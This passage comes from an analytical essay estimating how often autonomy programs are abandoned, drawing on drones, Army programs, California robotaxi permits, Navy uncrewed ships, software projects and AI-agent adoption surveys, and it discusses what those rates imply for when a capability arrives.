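| GAO, April 1997, as things stood then | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| The same eight, with final outcomes | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| The eight plus GAO's other cancellations | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| Labs and Christman, with final outcomes | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| All three lists merged | 16 | 5 | 31% |

These differences could arise without anyone distorting the record. GAO was reviewing the Pentagon's purchases since Vietnam, so it had no reason to include a CIA drone or one from the 1960s. The merged list is probably the best of the five, but two of its five successes were versions of nearly the same aircraft, since Predator was an enlarged Gnat. Counting them as one lowers the success rate to 4 in 15.

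Lists that contain only failures cannot give a failure rate, although people often cite them as if they did. *Top 10 Failed Defense Programs of the RMA Era* (Rodriguez, 2014) describes ten cancelled weapons and satellite programs that together cost nearly $53 billion. This shows that failure is expensive, but to tell whether it is common, readers would also need to know how many programs the Pentagon started.

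Counts of cancelled programs differ. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst, calculated that the whole Pentagon had cancelled 12 programs since 2001, according to CSBA's *Army Spent Over $32 Billion On Canceled Programs Since 1995*. Army reviewers counted 15 in the Army alone over almost the same years.

### The Army's major programs

The Army's figure comes from a panel led by Gilbert Decker, a former Army acquisition chief, and Louis Wagner, a retired general. The panel's report, the U.S. Army's *Army Strong* (2011), found that the Army had terminated 22 major programs between 1990 and 2010. It does not give the number of programs the Army began, so this is not a rate either. The panel separately counted five parts of Future Combat Systems, a planned network of crewed vehicles, robots and drones that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. Two of the five were drone programs. If Future Combat Systems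 counts once, the total is 18.

Elsewhere, the panel traced 40 major Army programs, mostly missiles, aircraft, armored vehicles and communication systems, from the start of full engineering development to low-rate production. The earliest was a missile from 1964. The Army had cancelled 23 percent of the programs and delayed 68 percent by an average of 2.1 years.

There are two reasons to think that 23 percent is too low for an autonomy program. The panel counted programs only from full engineering development, after sponsors had already dropped many weak ideas. The Pentagon ended the carrier strike drone program before that stage, so a count of this kind would not have included it. The panel's list also included programs whose outcomes were not yet known. It counted JLENS, a radar system carried by tethered airships, as alive in 2010, although the system had not yet reached production. In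 2015 one of the airships broke loose and dragged its cable across Pennsylvania, and the Army later gave up the program.

From 1995 to 2009 the Army spent about $98 billion on developing and testing equipment, not counting basic research, and about a third of that, $32 billion, went to programs it later cancelled. Future Combat Systems accounted for $19 billion. Without it, the share was about a quarter in the late 1990s and less than 2 percent in 2008. That decline must be partly an artifact of timing, because the panel could not know in 2010 which programs funded in 2008 the Army would later cancel.

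Measuring abandonment in dollars is useful to a finance minister who wants to know how much money is at risk. Counting programs is better for forecasting a single new program, because one very large failure can dominate the dollar figure.

### What became of California's permit holders

California's testing permit records, which go back to 2014, are a good source for a base rate because the state listed each company before anyone knew how its program would end. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Soriano, 2019), a set of slides by a deputy director of the Department of Motor Vehicles, lists all 68 companies that had received a permit to test with a safety driver by September 2019. Sixty-three of the permits were still active at that point.

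The number of active permits has since fallen. Connected Automated Driving's *Eighth company issued a driverless testing permit in California* (2021) reports 55 in May 2021. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists 30, and California DMV (2026) lists 26 as of October 2026. The fall in the total understates the number of companies that left, because five of the 26 are newcomers with no apparent link to any company on the 2019 list.

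Of the 68 companies, 16 still hold a testing permit under the same or nearly the same name. Four more appear to continue through a renamed or related firm. Baidu's permit seems to have passed to AutoMo and AutoX's to Tensor, since the DMV approved the same streets and hours for each pair. Volkswagen and Toyota hold permits through subsidiaries. The remaining 48 companies, or 71 percent, no longer hold a permit.

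Of the 20 that remain, four have permission to deploy their vehicles: Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox. Those four make up 6 percent of the original 68, while 24 percent are still testing and 71 percent have left. The success rate will be 29 percent if all those still testing eventually deploy, and 6 percent if none do. Mercedes-Benz might not count as a success, because its permit covers a Level 3 system, which still needs a driver, on freeways in daytime at up to 40 miles per hour.

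A count made in 2021 would have included Cruise as a success. *Has Tesla even applied for a permit to test driverless cars*, a forum thread that reproduces the DMV's list from that year, shows Cruise with a deployment permit alongside Nuro and Waymo. The formula for competing outcomes assumes that fielded programs stay fielded, so a forecaster who cares about lasting service has to follow the programs for longer.

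Holding a permit did not mean a company had a serious program. Permits lasted two years. The holders in 2019 included chipmakers, the online school Udacity and a regional branch of the motoring club AAA, which probably had no plans to run driverless taxis. The Detroit Bureau reported that 24 permit holders told the DMV they had not tested on the state's public roads in one reporting year. As a rough correction, removing 24 companies from the 68 raises the share that reached deployment from 6 percent to 9 percent.

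Losing a permit does not prove that a company abandoned its program. Companies do not have to report tests on private roads, in simulation or in other states, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). In 2019 the state's testing permits also excluded trucks over 10,000 pounds, so a company that switched to heavy trucks had to test them elsewhere. In some of the 48 departures, another company took over the program. Aurora acquired Uber's self-driving unit in 2020, and a Toyota subsidiary bought Lyft's in 2021. Both buyers still test in California, the Toyota subsidiary under the name Woven by Toyota.

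These corrections would lower the 71 percent figure, but probably not close to the Army's 23 percent. Cruise, Argo and Apple, which were among the best-funded companies on the list, all abandoned their programs.

### Software projects

Researchers have counted cancelled software projects for decades, and there are far more of them than cancelled drone projects. The most famous figure comes from The Standish Group, a consultancy that surveyed IT executives in the mid-1990s and reported that companies cancelled 31 percent of their software projects. Academics have criticized the group for not publishing the data behind its figures.

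Khaled El Emam and Güneş Koru got much lower numbers from web surveys of IT departments around the world. *A replicated survey of IT software project failures* (2008) reports that about 16 percent of projects were cancelled in 2005 and 12 percent in 2007. El Emam and Koru concluded that most projects deliver and that talk of a software crisis is perhaps exaggerated, though they still thought too many projects were cancelled or had poor results. Their respondents were volunteers, and people may prefer not to report a failure, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

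Larger numbers in news coverage often don't measure the share of projects cancelled. According to ITPro's *IT project failure rife, survey finds*, 43 percent of almost 400 IT professionals said that their organization had recently cancelled projects, which is a share of organizations. A company running five projects, each with an 11 percent chance of cancellation, has a 44 percent chance of cancelling at least one (1 − 0.89⁵). The survey's figure is therefore compatible with El Emam and Koru's lower one. The same confusion can arise when surveys report how many companies have abandoned an AI project.

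### Choosing a class for a new program

The share of programs abandoned varies about sixfold across these classes.

| Reference class | What counts as abandonment | Share abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Business software projects, 2007 | Cancelled before delivery | 12% |
| US Army major programs | Cancelled after full development began | 23% |
| American drones, all three lists merged | Program ended without entering service | 69% |
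| California permit holders, 2019 to 2026 | No longer holds a testing permit | 71% |
| American drones, GAO's two lists | Program ended without entering service | 79% |

The forecast for a robotic truck program depends much more on whether it is compared to payroll systems or reconnaissance drones than on any refinement of the arithmetic. The disagreement over how often software projects are abandoned, with estimates from 12 to 31 percent, makes a small difference by comparison, as does censoring in most of these counts.

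Every case belongs to many classes at once, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949 that a forecaster should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For a new military drone, that would be earlier military drones, but the statistics on them are not very reliable. Three of the eight drones of 1997 succeeded. If those eight were a random sample from a large number of similar programs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from 9 to 76 percent. The 40 Army programs give a much more precise estimate, but the rate they measure is less relevant to a new drone.

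One compromise is to combine the two. Suppose *x* of the *n* cases in the narrow class succeeded, and the success rate in the broad class is *r*. The forecaster treats the broad class as if it were worth *k* extra cases of the narrow kind:

combined rate = (*x* + *k* × *r*) / (*n* + *k*)

In the merged list, 5 of the 16 drone programs succeeded, or 31 percent. Of the Army's 40 major programs, 77.5 percent had not been cancelled, which is a generous value for *r* because some of them could still have failed. The combined success rate is about 41 percent if *k* is 4 and 49 percent if *k* is 10. The forecaster still has to judge how similar the classes are, but choosing *k* puts that judgment into a number that others can dispute.

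Which earlier programs count as similar should depend on why they ended. Business software mostly uses established methods, its customers can start with an unfinished version, and its faults rarely kill anyone. Autonomy programs usually lack at least one of these advantages. Software that sorts a company's invoices without supervision has all three, so the lower rates are a reasonable starting point for it, even though it meets the definition of an autonomy program. A robotaxi has none, and California's permit holders are the closest precedent. A cheap supply robot for an army at war falls somewhere in between, because soldiers can put up with faults and losses.

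A program should also be compared with others that have run as long. Three of the eight drones entered service, two of them within three years. Of the five programs still running after three years, only Global Hawk succeeded, so the success rate for a program of that age is 1 in 5 rather than 3 in 8. This sample is too small to show that older programs generally do worse. In the Army's larger sample, most programs ran late and the Army still completed them, so a delay alone is weak evidence that a program will fail.

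Forecasters should therefore choose the class before they look up its rate, just as they should fix the threshold for deployment in advance. A sponsor who wants money for a robotaxi could cite the 12 percent cancellation rate for software, and a skeptic could cite the 79 percent from GAO's lists of drones. Both numbers come from real counts, but the California permit holders resemble a robotaxi more closely than either class does. Their success rate so far is between 6 and 9 percent, with 16 companies still testing.

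## What cancelled programs say about when a capability arrives

Of the 68 companies that held California testing permits in September 2019, 48 had left by October 2026. Waymo stayed, and in September 2026 it gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state, according to the regulators' data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). A forecaster in 2019 could have correctly predicted both that a typical company would fail and that Californians would soon be able to hail a driverless taxi, because a capability needs only one program to succeed.

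### Forty attempts

Suppose 40 companies try to build the same machine, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success. The chance that all 40 fail is 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 98.5 percent. On average, 36 of the 40 will fail.

Now suppose all 40 companies need a sensor that nobody can yet make cheaply enough. There is a 20 percent chance that someone will solve this problem, and if so, each company has a 50 percent chance of finishing its machine. Each company's overall chance is still 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5), but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 20 percent, because all 40 fail if the sensor never arrives. A shared obstacle like this is called a common cause of failure.

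| Number of programs | Chance that at least one succeeds, independent programs | Chance that at least one succeeds, common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 20% |

If *q* is the chance of solving the shared sensor problem, *r* is each program's chance of success after that, and *n* is the number of programs, the chance of at least one success is *q* × (1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ). As *n* grows, this chance approaches *q*. Someone who wants the machine to exist should fund work on the sensor, since a forty-first company would add almost nothing to the chance of success.

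The first success also tends to come well before the typical one. Suppose 4 of the 40 companies succeed, each at a random time between 5 and 20 years after starting. On average, a success takes 12.5 years, but the earliest of the four takes 8 (5 + 15/5).

### Telling the two cases apart

The pattern of past results is more useful than the failure rate for judging whether programs fail independently or share an obstacle, because the failure rate averages 90 percent in both cases. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking the two cases equally likely and then sees the first ten programs fail. That result has a 35 percent chance if the programs are independent and an 80 percent chance if they share an obstacle. The forecaster should now put the probability of a shared obstacle at about 70 percent and the next program's chance of success at 3 percent.

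If instead the first two programs succeed, a common cause is five times as likely as independence, because two early successes suggest that the obstacle has gone. The third program's chance of success rises from 10 percent to 43 percent. With a common cause, successes should come in clusters after a long period with none.

From the Autonomous Land Vehicle's first demonstration in 1985 until 2020, nobody offered the public a driverless ride on ordinary streets. Then Waymo opened its service near Phoenix in October 2020, Cruise began charging for rides in June 2022, and the Chinese company Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing that August. Better machine learning, faster computers and cheaper laser sensors had become available to all three at about the same time. Early drone programs were similarly held back by the lack of a cheap way to determine a drone's position,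 which Ehrhard listed among their main problems. GPS removed that obstacle in the 1990s, shortly before Predator and Global Hawk entered service.

When outsiders can find out why programs failed, the reasons are better evidence than the dates. Programs that fail for different reasons, such as a bad specification for a video recorder or a faulty wing control, are nearly independent. If programs with different designs all stop at the same point, they probably share an obstacle. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo called gradually turning a driver-assistance system into a driverless one a "false summit". Tesla follows that route, using cameras in cars it sells to the public, while Waymo built a driverless car from the start and uses laser sensors and detailed maps as well as cameras. The two could fail for different reasons, though both depend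 on similar machine learning and on the patience of American regulators.

Programs are rarely independent of one another, and some of the links between them help later programs succeed. Stanford's Sebastian Thrun, whose car won DARPA's desert race in 2005, started Google's self-driving project in 2009. Chris Urmson, who had worked on Carnegie Mellon's winning car in DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, later led that project and then co-founded Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit. A cancelled program that trains engineers can improve the next one's chances, which is another reason not to treat its cancellation as a bad sign for the capability.

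### Shakeouts

Sometimes companies quit because the technology has started to work. Michael Gort and Steven Klepper, in *Time Paths in the Diffusion of Product Innovations* (1982), followed the makers of 46 new products, including zippers and electric blankets. In many of these industries, the number of producers rose for years and then fell sharply in what economists call a shakeout. Klepper later stressed that shakeouts usually happen while the industry's output is still growing. The United States had about 270 carmakers in 1909 and fewer than ten by 1941, but American factories increased production from about 120,000 cars in 1909 to about 4.5 million in 1929. The fate of the average carmaker was therefore a poor guide to the future of the car.

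*Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (Klepper, 1996) offers an explanation of why smaller companies leave an industry. Research that makes a product cheaper to produce costs the same however many units a company sells, but saves money on every unit. Suppose $100 million of research cuts the cost of a taxi ride by a dollar. A company that gives 200 million rides a year saves $200 million a year, while one that gives 20 million saves $20 million and needs five years to recover the money. The bigger company therefore does more research, which lowers its costs and lets it cut prices. At some point new companies stop entering, and the smaller ones leave. On this account, a company with a working machine can fail because it started late or grew slowly.

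Firms can leave an industry without a shakeout, because they also leave when the product never works. In a shakeout, total output grows as firms leave. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, Lyft sold its own in 2021 and Ford closed Argo in October 2022. Waymo was still tiny then, and even in May 2023 it gave only about 10,000 rides a week. These companies were giving up on a distant payoff, and no leader was forcing them out. By the time GM stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, Waymo had passed 150,000 paid rides a week, so GM's exit, and its remark about growing competition, fit Klepper's account much better than the earlier exits do.

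The self-driving industry still does not fully fit the pattern, in which new companies stop entering and the leader makes money from its size. Several of the companies that held California testing permits in October 2026 had entered since 2019, and Waymo apparently is not making money from its size.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and by February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 a week. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

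The company's current national total is less certain. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) estimates it by assuming that the San Francisco area's 1,200 cars give 1.4 million rides a month and that cars elsewhere are about as busy. But regulators' data show an average of about 1.3 million rides a month for all of California in July and August, so the 1.4 million probably includes Los Angeles. In September, California's roughly 2,100 cars gave 1.53 million rides. If the whole national fleet of about 3,800 cars was equally busy, it gave about 2.8 million rides a month, or 650,000 a week. Cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy, so the true figure may be lower.

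That counts as deployment, but hardly at scale. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. Californians drive something like 80 billion miles in a quarter, so Waymo's share was about 0.04 percent and would have to grow about 24-fold to reach 1 percent. Growth has also become less steady. September's rides were up 50 percent from a year earlier, but the quarter's total was down 3 percent from the previous quarter.

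Waymo's remote staff still help the cars. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in the quarter at which they did so, about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. If each stop took five minutes, the work would take about 13,500 hours, which 27 full-time employees could do in a quarter. Waymo needs more people than that because it has to cover the busiest moments, but far fewer than the thousands of drivers the fleet would otherwise employ. The fleet wastes more by driving empty, with no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of its miles, up from 41.1 percent the quarter before.

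Waymo's safety record is much stronger than it was when its cars had driven only 57 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive almost exactly that distance without a death to show that it matches human drivers. Waymo cannot claim to have passed that test, because people have died in crashes involving its cars, although in the known cases from 2025 other drivers hit the Waymo car.

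The size of the safety advantage depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports Waymo's claim of an 82 percent cut in injury crashes. Together with the 841 injury crashes avoided, this implies about 1,030 for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have reported only about 210 injuries over the same distance, which would make Waymo look barely better than average. Waymo's comparison is fairer, since city streets have many more injury crashes per mile than the country as a whole and people fail to report many of them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that independent researchers also found a large gap over about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

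Good average performance did not prevent trouble in one rare kind of situation. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 after some of its cars entered closed construction zones, and in June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles over the problem (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). It returned to freeways at the end of July. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every city.

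Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signaled, which Waymo had already corrected with new software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's only remedy was to stay off freeways. The company reported 11 such incidents between October 1 and November 9, with no collisions or injuries. Unlike with Cruise, the DMV did not restrict Waymo's service on ordinary streets.

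Waymo also has not answered Ford's objection that nobody had found a profitable business at scale. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. However, a company expanding into new cities will lose money for a while even if its established ones do well. Lenders were confident enough to lend Waymo $5 billion in October.

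Tesla has the boldest plans of Waymo's rivals. It began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and by October 2026 it also served Houston. Lambert (2026) notes in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo's latest extension alone was about as big as Tesla's whole Houston zone. Area is a poor measure of how many cars serve it, so the comparison favors whichever company draws its map more generously.

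Chinese companies were closer to Waymo's scale. Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in its best week of October 2025, and Pony.ai said the next month that its newest cars in Guangzhou were earning enough to cover their costs. Both claims are a year old and come from the companies. Still, driverless taxis would continue if Waymo closed.

### The Navy's uncrewed ships

Attempts at the same capability can also come one after another. In 2016 DARPA launched Sea Hunter, a 132-foot ship that can cross an ocean with no crew. In 2019 the US Navy planned to buy ten much larger uncrewed ships over five years for about $2.7 billion. Congress worried about engines running for weeks with no one aboard to repair them, and barred the purchase until the Navy showed that the machinery was reliable. In 2020 the Navy gave the company L3Harris $35 million for a medium-sized prototype, with an option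 to buy eight more.

Neither program produced a fleet. In 2025 the Navy merged the two into one called the Modular Attack Surface Craft (Vincent, 2026, *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*). By 2026 it was buying under yet another name. Seven companies tested vessels at sea, and the Navy chose three (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). In September it ordered ten ships from each, at an average of $40 million per ship. The first delivery is due before the end of September 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Navy to procure 30 robotic ships at an average cost of $40M*). Without waiting for these ships, the Navy sent an uncrewed vessel with the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* on October 8, 2026, the first time one had accompanied a carrier group.

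At least two of these programs failed, and the Navy has not yet fielded a fleet, but the capability has progressed fairly steadily over ten years. The Navy kept wanting the ships, and each new program started with more experience at sea.

Suppose a sponsor runs programs one after another rather than side by side, and each takes *d* years and has a chance *p* of success. If the sponsor always tries again after a failure, the average wait is *d*/*p* years, which is 12 years for three-year programs with a 25 percent chance. Cancellations then delay the capability but don't prevent it. If the sponsor gives up after two failures, however, the chance of ever getting the capability is only 44 percent (1 − 0.75²). The sponsor's persistence therefore matters as much as each program's odds, and persistence depends on doctrine. The Navy has persisted with uncrewed ships, but it changed the job of its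 carrier drone until the drone became a tanker, the MQ-25.

The order may still end as Hunter's did, with a few of the planned machines delivered and the rest cancelled. The Navy at least tested these vessels at sea first, though it has said little publicly about the results except that they were successful. Funding is another warning sign. Matthew Shortal, a senior official at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told a commission in September 2026 that he had seen reports of a split of 96 percent for crewed systems and 4 percent for uncrewed ones. When budgets come up, he said, "it just doesn't happen" (Seck, 2026, *Navy must ‘start killing manned programs,’ defense official says*). His office promotes new technology, so he had an interest in making this complaint.

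### What people forecast in the 2010s

Executives and engineers made many dated forecasts about self-driving cars, and most of the dates have now passed.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | Ford will have driverless cars with no steering wheel in ride services in 2021 | Ford closed Argo in 2022. Amazon's Zoox opened a service with such cars in 2025 |
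| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| 2017 | General Motors | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| 2018 | Rodney Brooks, roboticist | No driverless taxis with free choice of pickup and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024 |
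| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025 |

The optimists' dates for the first service were about two and a half to five years too early. Brin predicted five years and it took eight, while GM predicted two and it took four and a half. They were much further off on scale. Five years after Zimmer's date, self-driving cars provide only a small part of Lyft's rides, and Waymo's whole fleet is less than half a percent of Musk's million. Musk was counting customers' cars, which new software would turn into taxis overnight. This would have avoided the cost of building a fleet, but it required the software to be ready.

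Fields was wrong about Ford but roughly right about when the capability would arrive. People in Arizona could ride in a driverless taxi a year before his date, although it had a steering wheel. Attaching the date to the wrong program is an easy mistake for a chief executive, who is mostly asked about his own company.

Brooks was trying to correct the optimists, but his own forecast was eight years too late. Few riders would call Waymo's service different from the one he forecast, although one could dispute this because its cars sometimes stop a short walk from the requested address and Brooks has pointed to the role of remote staff. Adding four years to every optimistic date for a first service would have given more accurate forecasts than either the optimists or Brooks made, though nobody could have known in 2015 that four was the right number.

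The table is not a fair sample, because people remember bold forecasts that failed, and executives who are raising money have reason to make them. Executives still make bold forecasts. In February 2026 Waymo said it would expand to more than 20 additional cities during the year. It served six metropolitan areas then and 15 cities at the end of October, so it had added fewer than half of the planned cities with two months left.

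### From first demonstration to service

The gap between a convincing demonstration and the first real service can be measured in other fields too.

| Field | Early demonstration | First service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners that land themselves | US Army aircraft, 1937 | British European Airways, 1965 | 28 |
| Driverless trains | New York subway shuttle with an attendant, 1962 | Lille metro, 1983 | 21 |
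| Uncrewed spacecraft docking | Two Soviet craft, 1967 | Progress cargo ships, 1978 | 11 |
| Servicing satellites in orbit | DARPA's Orbital Express, 2007 | Northrop Grumman craft extends a commercial satellite's life, 2020 | 13 |
| Long-endurance drones | Amber, 1988 | Predator, 1996 | 8 |
| Robotaxis | DARPA's Urban Challenge, 2007 | Waymo, 2020 | 13 |
| Large carrier drones | X-47B, 2013 | MQ-25, expected 2029 | 13 so far |
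| Uncrewed warships | Sea Hunter, 2016 | First of 30 ships due by September 2027 | 10 so far |
| Automated highways | San Diego, 1997 | None | 29 so far |

Four of the nine cases reached service within 13 years, two took more than 20, and three are unfinished. The two slowest finished cases both carried passengers and replaced people who already did the job safely, so the machine had to meet a high safety standard. Predator was the quickest, and wartime commanders were asking for it. Robotaxis fit this pattern less well, since they also carry passengers and compete with human drivers but took only 13 years.

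The lag between demonstration and deployment depends heavily on which event counts as the demonstration. Robotaxis arrived in 2020, 35 years after the Autonomous Land Vehicle's first run but only five years after Google sent a blind man through Austin alone in one of its cars. The second lag is shorter partly because more of the work was done by then, so a lag from one field is a poor guide to another unless both demonstrations came at about the same stage. Deployment should take longer after a demonstration under prepared conditions, like the X-47B's landings, than after an unaccompanied ride in ordinary traffic.

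The table also overrepresents fields where service eventually came, because demonstrations that led nowhere are easy to forget. The only clear example of one in the table is automated highways. A complete list of impressive demonstrations would almost certainly have more blanks in the service column and a typical wait longer than 13 years, counting the waits that never end.

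## Whether AI agents belong with drones and self-driving cars

Convincing demonstrations of AI agents are now common. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks of many steps with tools, choosing the steps itself. Given a customer's complaint, for example, an agent might look up the order, check the refund policy, pay the refund and write a reply. The companies that make agents expect businesses to adopt them quickly. Someone who knows the history of drones and robotaxis might disagree, reasoning as follows:

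1. AI agents are ambitious autonomy programs.
2. Sponsors abandon most such programs.
3. Abandonment delays deployment.
4. The makers of agents have not allowed for that delay in their dates.

If all four premises are true, agents will reach deployment at scale later than their makers say.

The argument assumes that makers haven't already allowed for cancellations when choosing their dates, though people rarely say so. The record supports this assumption for robotaxis, because most companies' dates were years too early. How often sponsors abandon programs depends on the kind of program. About seven in ten American drone programs and California permit holders ended, but fewer than a quarter of the Army's major programs did. Abandonment also delays a capability much less when other programs pursue it independently. This history is a guide to AI agents only if they resemble the machines in it.

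An unsupervised refund agent meets the definition of an autonomy program, because a sponsor pays for it and it works with little moment-to-moment human control. But "program" can refer either to the work of a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which builds a model that can act as an agent, or to a retailer's project to use that model for refunds. The Army's Aquila program had to do both jobs, inventing the aircraft and fitting it into artillery units. A few developers supply the models for thousands of agent projects, and nearly all the figures on abandonment concern the customers' projects.

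### Abandoned agent projects

The best-known figure is a forecast by Gartner (2025), a firm that advises companies on technology. In June 2025 it predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of "agentic" AI projects, meaning projects that use agents, by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. The announcement also cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, which covered investment in agents. Nineteen percent said their organizations had invested significantly, 42 percent conservatively and 8 percent not at all, while the rest were waiting or unsure. Since the poll has no data on cancellations, the 40 percent is the judgment of Gartner's analysts.

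A rate just over 40 percent would fall between the rates for business software and drones, and would not support the claim that sponsors abandon most agent projects. Blake (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend*, reports Gartner's projection that spending on agentic AI will rise 139 percent in 2026, to $206.5 billion, which implies about $86 billion in 2025. Even if companies wrote off 40 percent of the 2026 spending, the remaining $124 billion would be well above the 2025 total.

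Gartner's adoption forecasts have shifted. In June 2025 it predicted that 33 percent of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40 percent would have agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026. The second forecast is higher and its date is more than a year earlier, though it may use a looser category.

Some AI agent projects may not involve agents. Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had real ones, and that many vendors were relabeling chatbots and older automation tools. The cancellation of a project built on a relabeled product is weak evidence about whether machines can work unsupervised.

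MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), published by MIT Media Lab researchers in July 2025, reports that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return on generative AI, after companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion in it. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes another passage from the report, which states that 5 percent of "integrated AI pilots" were earning millions and most of the others had no measurable effect on profit. Estrada (2025), writing in Fortune, described the result as about 5 percent of pilot programs achieving rapid revenue growth.

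A 95 percent failure rate among pilots is different from 95 percent of organizations getting nothing. If each pilot had an independent 5 percent chance of success, an organization running ten would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one success. At that success rate, 95 percent of organizations would get nothing only if most had run a single pilot or a few firms accounted for most of the successes.

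Estrada writes that the research drew on 150 interviews. A random sample of that size could easily distinguish 5 percent from 20 percent, so the uncertainty comes mainly from how the researchers chose the people and what they counted as a return. Companies also don't necessarily abandon a pilot that has no measurable effect on profit. For example, a tool that saves each employee an hour a week can stay in use for years without showing up in the accounts.

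Later surveys asked about abandonment more directly. The news agency ANI's *AI Rollback* (2026) reports one by CambrianEdge.ai, and Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports another, on customer-facing agents. SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) reports a third. Blake's *Large Enterprises Cut AI Spend After Majority Miss ROI Targets* (2026) describes research by the consultancy Forrester on whether projects earned what companies had hoped.

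| Source | Date | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | June 2025 | Agentic projects that companies will cancel by the end of 2027 (forecast) | Over 40% |
| MIT NANDA | July 2025 | Organizations with no return on generative AI | 95% |
| *AI Rollback* | June 2026 | Organizations that abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives | 18% |
| Digital Journal | June 2026 | Enterprises that withdrew a customer-facing agent after deployment | 74% |
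| SnapLogic | November 2026 | Enterprises that abandoned agentic projects | 54% |
| Blake, on Forrester | December 2026 | Large companies' AI projects that missed their target return | 75% |

Only Gartner's forecast is for the share of projects that companies cancel. The 18, 54 and 74 percent are shares of companies that abandoned at least one project or agent. If each company ran five projects with the same independent chance of abandonment, and a share *s* of companies abandoned at least one, the chance for a single project is 1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/5), or about 4, 14 and 24 percent. Those rates are close to the ones for business software and the Army's major programs. If each company ran only one project, the project rates would equal the company rates, and two of the three would support the argument from history.

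SnapLogic sells software that connects companies' systems, so it has an interest in reporting that many agent projects fail for lack of preparation. In the same survey, 85 percent of respondents considered themselves prepared to scale up agents. Hale (2026) apparently describes the same survey a day later in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, but refers to abandoned "AI projects" in general, which makes the finding sound broader than it is.

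The Forrester figure is not a cancellation rate either, because a project can miss its target and still make money. According to Blake, companies were moving money from company-wide AI systems to narrower automation, such as order tracking and returns, which counts as absorption under the definition used here. Blake also said that some had reduced calls to their call centers as a result.

### Agents in regular use

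Agents have gone furthest in software work. Programmers use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex every day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and that they wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Everyday use of coding agents counts as deployment because the intended users rely on them for real work. Programming suits agents because a programmer can test the result and return to the previous version if it is wrong.

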